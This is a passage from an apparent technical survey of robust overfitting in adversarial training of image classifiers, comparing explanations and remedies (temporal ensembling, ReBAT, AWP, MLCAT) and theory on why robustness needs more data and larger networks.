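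Hard images also seem to drive robust overfitting. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time. The easiest 10,000 produced no robust overfitting, a random 10,000 produced some, and the hardest 10,000 produced the most. In a run on the full training set, the loss on the hard images fell fastest late in training, as robust test error rose. Liu and colleagues also found that adding harder images could still help, as long as training stopped early.

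In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined what happens to CIFAR-100 test images. They call a training image atypical if its memorization score is above 0.15, as around 40% are. Atypical test images are those a network gets right largely because it trained on a similar atypical image. The table compares two checkpoints from one PGD training run, the one with the best robust accuracy and a later one with the best clean accuracy.

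| Test images | Accuracy | Best robust checkpoint | Best clean checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Clean | 90.6% | 88.3% |
| Typical | Robust | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical | Clean | 29.5% | 40.1% |
| Atypical | Robust | 7.7% | 8.3% |

Between the two checkpoints, the network's clean accuracy on atypical images rises by more than ten points, but its robustness on them barely improves, and its robustness on typical images falls by eight points. This could explain why clean accuracy rises slightly during robust overfitting while robust accuracy falls. It also complicates the definition of memorization, because fitting an unusual image of a bird helps the network label similar birds but adds hardly any robustness on them.

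To check that atypical images reduce robust accuracy on typical ones, Xu and colleagues trained a network without the atypical images. Its final robust accuracy on typical test images was 52%, compared with 44% when all the atypical images were included. They suspect that the harm comes from atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. They found no such harm in ordinary training. Their remedy gives less weight to atypical images that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class, and adds a term that keeps the classes apart. It raised clean accuracy from 56.9% to 59.5% but left robust accuracy at about 27%, the same as the best checkpoint of plain PGD training.

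The memorization scores in this study come from ordinary training, and adversarially trained networks may well memorize additional images. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports that adversarially trained networks tend to memorize more of their training images than ordinarily trained networks do. This is one explanation of why they also leak more private information about their training data.

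### One-hot labels and temporal ensembling

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which assign 100% to one class and zero to all the others. Such a label may suit a clear photograph of a truck, but some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack moves them closer still. If a blurry animal could be a cat or a deer, "100% cat" is a poor target for the attacked version even if the animal is a cat. In their account, the network fits the clear images first, and robust overfitting begins when it starts to memorize the overconfident labels of the ambiguous ones.

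They offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting disappeared in their runs when the attack budget was small, as it should if attacks cause the labels to be unsuitable. Second, the hard images are largely the same for different networks. When two networks were trained from different random starts, the same image had the higher loss under attack in about 92% of image pairs (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85). For two different network designs, the figure was 89%. Many of the hardest images are difficult for people to recognize, and some may have the wrong label.

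Neither finding shows that the labels are the cause. A smaller budget makes all of adversarial training easier, and an image can be hard for every network even if its label is suitable. A better test is to change the labels and see whether overfitting stops.

Temporal ensembling, the remedy that Dong and colleagues propose, comes close to such a test. For each training image, the method keeps a running average of the network's predictions on the clean version, giving each new epoch a weight of one tenth. The loss penalizes the squared distance between this average and the prediction on the attacked image. If the average for an ambiguous image is 60% cat, the penalty discourages the network from pushing its prediction on the attacked version towards 100%. The penalty starts small and grows, so the network can first learn the clear images from their ordinary labels.

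The table shows AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 47.9% | 41.6% |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 82.4% | 50.4% | 49.4% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 83.7% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

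Temporal ensembling removes most of the decline. With PGD training it also raises the peak by about 2.5 points, which early stopping can't do. Temporal ensembling had similar effects on SVHN, where the final AutoAttack score of PGD training rose from 38.2% to 50.6%. On a Wide ResNet, accuracy under ten-step PGD still dropped by 2.7 points.

Dong and colleagues report that temporal ensembling gives better robustness than several rival methods, but this depends on the attack. It leads under PGD. Under AutoAttack, its final score of 49.6% is slightly below those of self-adaptive training (49.7%), which also uses the network's own predictions, and a method that combines softer labels with averaged weights (49.8%). These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the three methods are best regarded as tied. Plain label smoothing, which lowers the confidence of every label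 equally, finished at only 44.4%.

So it seems to matter which labels become softer. Lee and colleagues tested this by softening each label in proportion to how hard the image had been in the first 90 epochs. On a Wide ResNet, under an adaptive variant of AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.0%. Spreading the same total softening evenly over all images gave 52.0%, and temporal ensembling reached 52.8% in their own comparison.

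This is fairly good evidence that confident labels on hard images contribute to robust overfitting. Temporal ensembling is weaker evidence than targeted smoothing because its penalty also pulls the prediction on the attacked image toward the prediction on the clean image, much as TRADES does, and that could help for other reasons.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* tests softer labels that come from a second network, the teacher, whose predictions are used to train a student. Across five such training methods, the student's robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points with a teacher that was confident about the hardest images, and by 0.5 points with one that was uncertain about them. The two teachers also differ in other ways, but in a larger set of teachers, those that were more uncertain about these images also tended to have more robust students.

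Results from the same study cast doubt on the idea that the images are simply ambiguous. For each network design, 60 networks were trained in six different ways, and the study counted the training images that all 60 got wrong under attack at their robust peaks. There were 5,217 for ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for a much larger Wide ResNet. If unsuitable labels were the whole problem, network size shouldn't matter so much. The study's explanation is that larger networks may use robust features that smaller ones can't represent. Larger networks may also have memorized more of the hard images by the time they reach their peak.

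## Why does fitting the training attacks harm robustness on new images?

In real runs, robust accuracy on test images falls after its peak, so late training must change the network's predictions around images outside the training set. Memorizing the training images need not cause this decline. A network could fit the region around each training image and leave its predictions everywhere else unchanged, in which case robust accuracy would rise on the training images and stay flat on the test images.

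Researchers have proposed several explanations, most with a remedy that also tests the explanation. If an explanation is right, removing the proposed cause should stop the decline in robust accuracy. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training copies the label of each clean image to its attacked version. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that the copied label is often slightly wrong. Suppose an attack makes cat pictures a little more dog-like, so that "90% cat, 10% dog" would describe them better. Labels drawn from those probabilities would be "dog" about a tenth of the time, but the copied labels are all "cat". They count this mismatch as at least 10% label noise, and label noise is known to cause overfitting in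 ordinary training.

They also prove a lower bound on the noise. For an attack computed with an ideal classifier, one that knows the true class probabilities, the share of wrong labels p satisfies, apart from a small sampling error:

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_{\max}$$

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images, L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes, and the two σ values are its smallest and largest curvature near the image. The first term grows with the attack budget and the ambiguity of the images, and is zero when every image is perfectly clear. This fits the finding that robust overfitting disappears at small budgets or when the training set contains only the clearest images.

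We can't use the bound to estimate how much noise CIFAR-10 has, because nobody knows the true probabilities or their curvature. There is also the objection that most photographs attacked at 8/255 still look like their original class to people, so the true label may not change much.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 training images once, then used standard training on the fixed, perturbed images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. Networks trained on the unmodified images or on images with random Gaussian noise didn't, even when the noise was at 80/255. So overfitting depends less on the size of the change than on whether it pushes an image towards another class while the label stays the same.

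The proposed remedy replaces the copied labels with the predictions of a teacher, here an earlier adversarially trained copy of the same network. A temperature T above 1 makes these predictions less confident, and λ sets their weight relative to the original label. For an image labeled cat, with λ = 0.8, a teacher prediction of 60% cat becomes a label of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%, or 68% cat. The method picks the T and λ for which the adjusted predictions best match the labels of attacked validation images.

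| Labels for the attacked images | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the clean images | 47.4% | 41.4% | 5.9 |
| From a teacher, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.4 |
| From a teacher, T = 1.47, λ = 0.8 (chosen by the method) | 49.1% | 48.8% | 0.3 |

The decline nearly disappears, as it also does on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The second and third rows both use soft labels from a teacher, but the better-calibrated labels work much better. A teacher doesn't always help, however. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports that a network taught by its own best checkpoint overfits less than usual, while one taught by its own last checkpoint overfits more.

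### An unbalanced game

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) look for the cause in the contest between the attack and the trainer (the algorithm that updates the weights), which ordinary training lacks. In their runs with a constant learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy levels off for the rest of training. Robust overfitting follows whenever they cut the rate, regardless of the epoch.

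Their explanation uses the idea of non-robust features, which goes back to a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and co-authors. These are patterns that help to predict an image's class but that a small change can erase or reverse, and people mostly don't notice them. To make a network mistake a cat for a dog, the attack adds non-robust dog features to the cat picture. The decline then comes about in four steps:

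1. Before the cut, the network can't fit these added features. Wang and colleagues attacked the training images using the network from epoch 60, kept the images that fooled it, and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a cut in the learning rate, the later networks got fewer than 25% right.
2. After the cut, the trainer can make finer adjustments around individual images, and the network classifies most of those old attacks correctly.
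3. Many of the attacked cats contain dog features. By learning to call these pictures cats, the network also learns to connect some dog features with the label "cat".
4. At test time, an attacker who starts from a dog can add more of these dog features, and the network answers "cat". Previously the attacker had to bring in features of a different class, which are harder to find from a picture of a dog.

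The third step depends on the attacks containing real information about the wrong class. To check this, Wang and colleagues took attacked training images that had fooled the network, labeled them with the wrong class, and continued with ordinary training. The network reached more than 55% accuracy on clean test images, measured against their correct labels. With random labels in training, accuracy fell to about 10%.

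The fourth step implies that if the network often mistook training cats for dogs before the cut, it should mistake more attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation across pairs of classes grows steadily after the cut and stays close to zero without one. The table of test errors, which counts how often each class is mistaken for each other class, also becomes more symmetric. When they used the epoch-60 network to evaluate the successful test attacks, they found that the attacked images contained fewer and fewer features of the class that the overfitted network assigned to them, as expected if the attacker has found a shortcut.

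#### Is the learning-rate cut the cause?

The learning rate cut is probably not essential. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a Wide ResNet at a fixed learning rate and still saw robust test error rise. It fell again only after about 1,000 epochs, so robust overfitting looks like the early part of a double descent over training time. A medium-sized network overfitted without recovering, and a small one never overfitted. In the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, robust test error also rose before any cut. It is safer to say that overfitting begins once the network can fit the attacks on particular images, and that lowering the learning rate is one way to make it able to do so.

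The experiment with frozen attacks also counts against the game explanation, because a network overfitted even though no opponent was adapting to it. The result still fits the false-features explanation, because a frozen image of an attacked cat also has dog features and the label "cat".

Wang and colleagues varied the attack budget from zero to 20/255 and found that overfitting worsened up to about 10/255 and then lessened. They explain that a weak attack adds few features worth memorizing, while a very strong one adds more than the network can fit. If label noise grows with the budget, overfitting should keep getting worse, so the label-noise explanation must also assume that noise harms robustness only if the network can fit it.

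#### Restoring the balance

The remedy, ReBAT, weakens the trainer in two ways. It cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor, and it keeps a second copy of the network whose weights φ are a running average of the trained weights θ. An extra term in the loss penalizes disagreement between the two copies on the attacked image x′:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\big\|\, f_\varphi(x')\big)$$

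A second version, ReBAT++, also strengthens the attack after the cut. Training at 12/255 improved robustness, but training at 16/255 lowered it, presumably because the stronger attack also kept the network from learning useful features.

With plain PGD training, robust accuracy fell from 47.5% at the best checkpoint to 42.3% at the end. With ReBAT it went from 51.1% to 51.2%, and with ReBAT++ from 51.5% to 51.4%. The final checkpoint can score higher than the "best" one because the best was chosen by its accuracy against PGD on validation images. Clean accuracy was about the same with ReBAT as with plain PGD training, but about three points lower with ReBAT++.

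These scores support the idea that limiting the trainer helps. They are weaker evidence for the game explanation, because the added term also gives the network softer targets and flattens its loss.

### Sharp minima

A trained network's weights are near a minimum of the loss, and the minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured sharpness by moving the weights in random directions and computing new attacks on the training images at every point. Earlier studies had found no clear link between sharpness and robustness, but they reused attacks computed on the original network, which understates the loss.

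With fresh attacks, a flatter loss was clearly linked to a smaller gap between training and test robustness, both during training and across training methods. The loss stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, and it became sharper as the gap widened. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found the same pattern over a wider set of methods, measuring flatness under both average and worst-case changes to the weights.

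A flat loss is not enough for high robust test accuracy. Neither is a small gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, since an untrained network would have no gap. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap but not the highest robust test accuracy, because the network's robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%.

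Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images. Write ρ(w) for the average loss on attacked training images at weights w. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes ρ(w), and AWP minimizes the worst value nearby:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{v}\ \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each round of training first attacks the batch of images with PGD. It then shifts the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, limiting the shift in each layer to a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, makes the update, and removes the shift. A fit to one image that depends on precisely tuned weights is unlikely to survive the shift, whereas a pattern that thousands of images share is more likely to.

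In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) reached 50.1% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 49.9% at the end of training. Averaging the weights over training is a simpler way to find flatter minima. It raised peak robust accuracy to 49.9%, but the final figure was only 43.8%, because the averaged network eventually gets worse if the networks being averaged keep getting worse.

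In 2021, Tianlong Chen and four co-authors combined weight averaging with soft labels from teacher networks, a method they called learned smoothening. It scored 49.8% and 49.4%. Since averaging alone leaves most of the decline in robust accuracy, the soft labels seem to prevent much of it.

Sharpness is therefore hard to separate from the other explanations. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) changed only the labels, softening them with the network's own predictions, and the loss still became flatter. The sharp minimum may simply result from memorizing the training images. AWP acts on sharpness directly and stops the decline in robust accuracy, but it also makes the training images harder to fit, which should help under every explanation here.

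### Which training images do the damage

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed attacked images in various ranges of loss from training. They concluded that when the attack is strong, robust overfitting results from the images with a small loss, which the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

Removing images also shrinks the training set, so their remedy, MLCAT, keeps them. Whenever the loss on an attacked image falls below a chosen minimum, MLCAT raises it, for example by perturbing the weights as in AWP. With a minimum of zero, MLCAT is ordinary adversarial training. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the version with weight perturbation scored 50.7% at its best checkpoint and 50.3% at the end of training.

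This result appears to contradict Liu and colleagues' evidence that hard images drive overfitting, but the two may be compatible. The loss on hard images falls fastest late in training, so some of the images with a small loss at that point are probably hard ones that the network has just memorized. MLCAT would then work by preventing the last stage of that memorization. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require separate tests that remove either the images that were easy all along or those that became easy only late in training.

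*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combines two remedies, soft labels and weight perturbation. If they fixed separate problems, using both should help more than using one. But adding temporal ensembling, which softens the labels, to MLCAT, which perturbs the weights, did not improve robust accuracy, and the combination behaved almost exactly like MLCAT alone. With MLCAT, the network's average probability for the correct class on training images was still only about 0.4 at epoch 200, so there was little overconfidence for temporal ensembling to limit.

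### How memorization can coexist with clean accuracy

A complete explanation must also explain why clean accuracy stays high while robust accuracy falls. Li and Li give two theoretical reasons why this might happen.

The first concerns network size. Let D be the number of values in an image and N the number of training images. If a network of moderate size can classify clean images well, adding about N × D weights, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for it to also memorize every training image robustly. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million. For some classification problems, a network needs a number of weights exponential in D to be robust on new images. Robust memorization can therefore take far fewer weights than robustness on new images, but the exponential figure is for the worst case, and photographs may be much easier.

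A second explanation comes from Li and Li, who analyze adversarial training of a two-layer network on artificial images made of patches. One patch contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. The network first learns the signal. But the attack can remove nearly all of the signal from a training image, so learning it better soon stops lowering the loss under attack. The network then memorizes the noise patches, which differ for every image, and uses them to recognize individual training images. New images keep their signal when they aren't attacked, so clean accuracy is high. Robust accuracy is low because the attack removes nearly all of that signal and the memorized noise doesn't appear in new images.

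In a simulation with 20 training images, the classifier reached 100% robust accuracy on those images. On test images, it reached 98.5% clean accuracy but only 17.5% robust accuracy. The 17.5% figure is less informative than it looks because the stated attack budget equals the strength of the signal, so an attacker could erase the signal and leave nothing for a robust classifier to use.

This theory explains the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new images better than it explains why robust accuracy on new images declines. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the theory to show how memorization can cause harm. Its setting has two kinds of signal, and the network can represent only one. Images with the other kind are "unlearnable" for this network, although a larger one might learn them.

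If all the training images are learnable, the network learns the signal, its loss gradients fade, and its response to noise stays negligible. Its robust test error then approaches zero. If even a few images are unlearnable, their gradients persist, and the network can reduce their loss only by memorizing their noise, which makes it sensitive to particular noise directions. An attacker can add one of these directions to a new image and overpower the signal the network learned correctly. In the proof, robust test error then rises to about one half or more, even on learnable images.

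The proofs assume a simplified attack that favours this outcome. During training the attack can change only the signal patch, while at test time it can change every patch. Real PGD training perturbs all the pixels, so it would penalize some of the sensitivity to noise.

An experiment on real images supports the main claim. The researchers started with learnable CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with images that networks of the same design had consistently failed to learn. With PGD training, the gap between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set widened as the share of unlearnable images rose.

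The study applies this to adversarial distillation, the training of a student network on a robust teacher's predictions. Confident predictions on the unlearnable images produce almost the same gradients as hard labels, so the student memorizes those images, while uncertain predictions remove most of the pressure to do so. In the experiment with replaced images, a student with an uncertain teacher kept its robust test accuracy even when 20% of the images were replaced. Its robust training accuracy stayed below 100%, apparently because it had learned not to fit the replaced images.

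This also explains why more robust teachers often produce less robust students. Across public robust networks, a teacher's own AutoAttack score correlated negatively with the student's robust accuracy, while its uncertainty on the unlearnable images did not. In the comparison of five distillation methods described earlier, the confident teacher's students finished with an average accuracy of 40.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for the uncertain teacher's students.

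### One process or several?

Most of these explanations seem to describe parts of the same process. Late in training, the network becomes confident about attacked images that it can't classify from patterns shared with other images. Training on hard labels pushes it to do so, and a low learning rate makes it possible. As a result, the weights end up in a sharp minimum, and the false features or memorized noise the network has learned make it less robust on new images.

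The first two explanations are especially similar, because a cat with dog features and the label "cat" is in effect a mislabelled example of those features. Both predict that frozen attacks cause overfitting and random noise doesn't, and that confusing cats with dogs in training leads to confusing dogs with cats in testing. They differ on whether the whole picture has become ambiguous. People still recognize most images perturbed at 8/255, so the feature explanation is more plausible for clear photographs, though ambiguity may matter for hard ones.

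Researchers still disagree about why some images are unlearnable. The number of these images falls sharply as networks grow, which suggests a mismatch between the images and the network more than unsuitable labels. It is also unsettled whether images that were easy from the start contribute to the decline in robustness on new images.

Showing that a remedy works can't settle these questions, because nearly every remedy makes the training attacks harder to fit with confidence. Wang and colleagues interpret soft labels, flat minima and stronger data augmentation as ways to rebalance the game they describe, but the other explanations could account for the same remedies just as easily.

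### Stopping the decline and raising the peak

A remedy for robust overfitting can keep the final checkpoint as good as the best one, or it can make the best checkpoint better. Early stopping already does the first, so only the second improves on a well-run baseline. Wang and colleagues tested most of the remedies on a larger network, a Wide ResNet, and measured robustness with AutoAttack. Clean accuracy refers to the best checkpoint.

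| Training method | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.4% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| Weight averaging | 87.7% | 52.7% | 46.3% |
| Temporal ensembling | 86.0% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Soft labels and weight averaging (Chen) | 87.5% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| AWP | 85.6% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | not given | 54.7% | 54.6% |
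| ReBAT | 85.3% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| ReBAT++ | 81.7% | 54.8% | 54.9% |

Five of the methods almost completely remove the decline in robust accuracy. ReBAT ends training 8.9 points ahead of PGD, but stopping PGD early would recover 6.1 of those points. ReBAT's peak is 2.8 points higher than PGD's. The differences among the last three rows are smaller than the test's sampling error.

Some of these gains look larger under weaker attacks. MLCAT's best checkpoint scored 64.7% on this network under 20-step PGD, about five points above ReBAT, but it had no lead under AutoAttack.

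Removing the decline makes longer training worthwhile again. Wang and colleagues combined ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. On the ResNet-18, extending training from 200 to 500 epochs with this combination raised final robust accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3%. Weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.1 points from the same extension.

Much of the robust generalization gap remains even when robust test accuracy barely declines after its peak. In the distillation experiments, students of the uncertain teacher showed almost no such decline, but their robust accuracy was still 28 points higher on training images than on test images.

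## Why does robust generalization need more data and larger networks?

Even the remedies that stop robust accuracy from declining leave it far lower on test images than on training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the training sets may be too small. Their Wide ResNet fitted the CIFAR-10 training images completely under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test images. Its clean accuracy was near 87%. On MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to the training figure.

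Some of the CIFAR-10 gap was probably robust overfitting, which nobody had described in 2018. But early stopping recovers only about eight points on a similar network, and robust accuracy at its peak is still almost 30 points below clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial problem, simple enough for proofs, to find out whether the same number of images can be enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robustness.

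### Many weak clues

In the Gaussian model, an image is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. A hidden vector θ is the typical image of class +1, and −θ is the typical image of class −1. Each image is the typical image of its class with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every number.

Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is either 1 or −1, and σ is 5. Each value alone is very weak evidence of the class, because the noise is five times as large as the signal, but all 10,000 values together identify the class almost perfectly.

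A simple way to learn θ is to flip the sign of the training images from class −1 and average all the images. Rescaling the average to length 1 gives a weight vector w. The classifier computes the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ for a new image x and outputs +1 if the sum is positive.

As in the cat and dog example, the attacker does best to push every value against the sign of its weight. With a budget of ε, this lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For an image of class +1, the average score under attack, or robust margin, is therefore:

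$$\langle w, \theta\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The noise in the score has standard deviation σ, so the two error rates are

$$\text{clean error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The table gives typical values for an attack budget of 0.25, a quarter of the signal in each value.

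| Training images | Average clean score | Loss to the attacker | Robust margin | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.61 | 19.95 | −0.34 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 4 | 37.14 | 19.98 | 17.16 | almost 0 | 0.03% |
| θ known exactly | 100 | 25 | 75 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With one training image, the classifier makes about one error in 23,000 on clean images but is right slightly less than half the time under attack. The weights learned from one image are mostly noise. Their errors largely cancel out in the sum on a clean image, but not under attack, because the attacker can exploit a wrong weight as well as a right one. Three more training images nearly double the score on clean images but hardly change the amount the attacker can take off it.

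The difference grows with the dimension. With d at 100 million and σ at 50, the ordinary task is about as easy as before. Training on one image still gives a clean error of about 0.003%, but the robust error is practically 100%. The robust margin turns positive only at about 104 images. The robust error drops abruptly around that point, from about 75% at 100 images to 0.2% at 120.

When the weights are mostly noise and ε is small, setting the robust margin to zero shows that roughly (2/π)ε²σ² images are needed. For one image to remain enough for clean accuracy, σ can grow only as fast as d^{1/4}, so σ² grows like √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove this result in general form. With θ of length √d and σ at most a constant times d^{1/4}, one image is enough for a clean error of 1%, and a constant times ε²√d images are enough for a robust error of 1%, as long as ε is at most 1/4. When ε is below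 about d^{−1/4}/4, one image is enough for robustness too.

### Why a better algorithm can't avoid the cost

Averaging is a crude method, so a cleverer algorithm might need fewer images. Schmidt and colleagues rule out a large improvement. They draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian distribution, set σ to a constant times d^{1/4}, and show that every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half if the number of images n satisfies

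$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for some constant c. The bound applies to neural networks of any size and to algorithms with unlimited computing time. One half is also the highest lower bound possible here, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on one of the two classes.

The proof starts from the best estimate of θ after n training images, which is the average image multiplied by n/(σ² + n), a factor that shrinks it towards zero. Given the training data, new images of class +1 are spread around this estimate, and new images of class −1 are spread in the same way around its negative. If no entry of the estimate is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them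 apart.

This attacker uses only two fixed changes, one per class, and computes them from the training data without looking at the classifier. The same changes therefore work against every classifier trained on those images. This is an extreme form of the transfer between networks that Goodfellow and colleagues saw in practice.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log d and by constants, which can be large in a concrete case. When d is 100 million, σ is 50 and ε is 0.25, the proof shows that any algorithm trained on four images has an expected robust error of at least 48%, but it gives only a weak bound for more images. Averaging needs about 104 images, and a better method might need fewer.

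### When images are nearly black and white

The Gaussian model suggests that robustness requires much more data for all high-dimensional images, which doesn't fit the good results on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues explain the difference with a second model in which every value in an image is either 1 or −1. Each value matches the corresponding value in the typical image of its class with probability 1/2 + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise.

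With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each value agrees 60% of the time. As in the Gaussian model, one image is enough to train an ordinary classifier with far less than 1% error. A linear classifier is still easy to attack, even if it is built from the exact typical images. The average signal in each value is only 2τ, or 0.2, so an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.2 can reverse the average score. Against smaller changes, a linear classifier again needs many more images to be robust than to be accurate.

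But a slightly different classifier removes the problem. It replaces every non-negative value with 1 and every negative value with −1 before computing the weighted sum. An attack with a budget of 0.9 can turn a 1 into 0.1, but this thresholding step turns it back into 1. Attacks with any budget below 1 therefore have no effect, so one training image is enough for robust accuracy as well.

MNIST images are close to this model because most of their pixels are almost fully black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the layer gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness with no other change to the network or its training. The layer supplies knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn from data.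 It adds no capacity, because the original network could have learned such a layer itself.

The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. High robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues also tested how the number of training images affects real networks. They trained on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, each with equal numbers of every class and each containing the next smaller subset. The attack was 20-step PGD. For every subset size and attack budget, they reported the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes, to measure the difficulty of the dataset rather than of one particular setting.

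On all three datasets, a given level of robust accuracy required many more training images than the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show where its robust accuracy would level off.

This experiment shows that data matters for robustness, but it can't confirm the √d law because the dimension of the images never changes. Any harder task would also need more images to reach the same accuracy.

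#### From the Gaussian model to photographs

Putting CIFAR-10's 3,072 values per image into the formula does not give the number of images it requires. In the model, each value carries a fixed amount of evidence for one class, and the number of images required depends on the size of the attack budget relative to that amount. In a photograph, a single pixel gives almost no evidence of whether the picture shows a cat, because the cat can be anywhere in the picture and of any colour.

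Schmidt and colleagues give two more reasons why the lower bound may not apply to real images. The noise may be smaller than in the model, or an algorithm may work well for the kind of θ that occurs in practice while failing for most others. The proof covers only algorithms with no advance knowledge of what kind of θ to expect. Image recognition networks already have some of this knowledge built in. For example, their convolutional layers apply the same filters across the image. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more knowledge could reduce the need for data, as thresholding does on MNIST.

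Later theory has mostly used models of this kind. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affects robustness. They conclude that robust classifiers need more training images than merely accurate ones, especially in high dimensions, but note that most of the proofs assume simple artificial distributions with properties that real datasets lack.

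### The law of robustness

Robust generalization might require larger networks as well as more data. Fitting n numbers usually takes about n adjustable weights, yet modern networks have far more. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) propose that the extra weights are necessary for a smooth fit. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the most that the output of a network f can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If the constant is small, a small attack can't change the output by much.

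For a network with p weights that fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow, they prove, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Keeping the Lipschitz constant small as the problem grows therefore requires about n × d weights, d times as many as an ordinary fit. For CIFAR-10 this is 154 million weights, the same number as for robust memorization. With a hundredth as many weights, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is ten times higher.

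The main argument is short if the labels are random, half +1 and half −1, and the network has to match them all:

1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If its Lipschitz constant is L, it can't give both answers often, and the rarer answer has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n labels call for that rarer answer, so the chance that one fixed function matches all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
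3. A network with p weights can compute only about exp(p) functions that differ noticeably, again up to logarithms.
4. One of these functions is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

The law's bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump of the right height at every training point. It fits the data with a small Lipschitz constant and only n(d + 1) parameters.

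#### Assumptions

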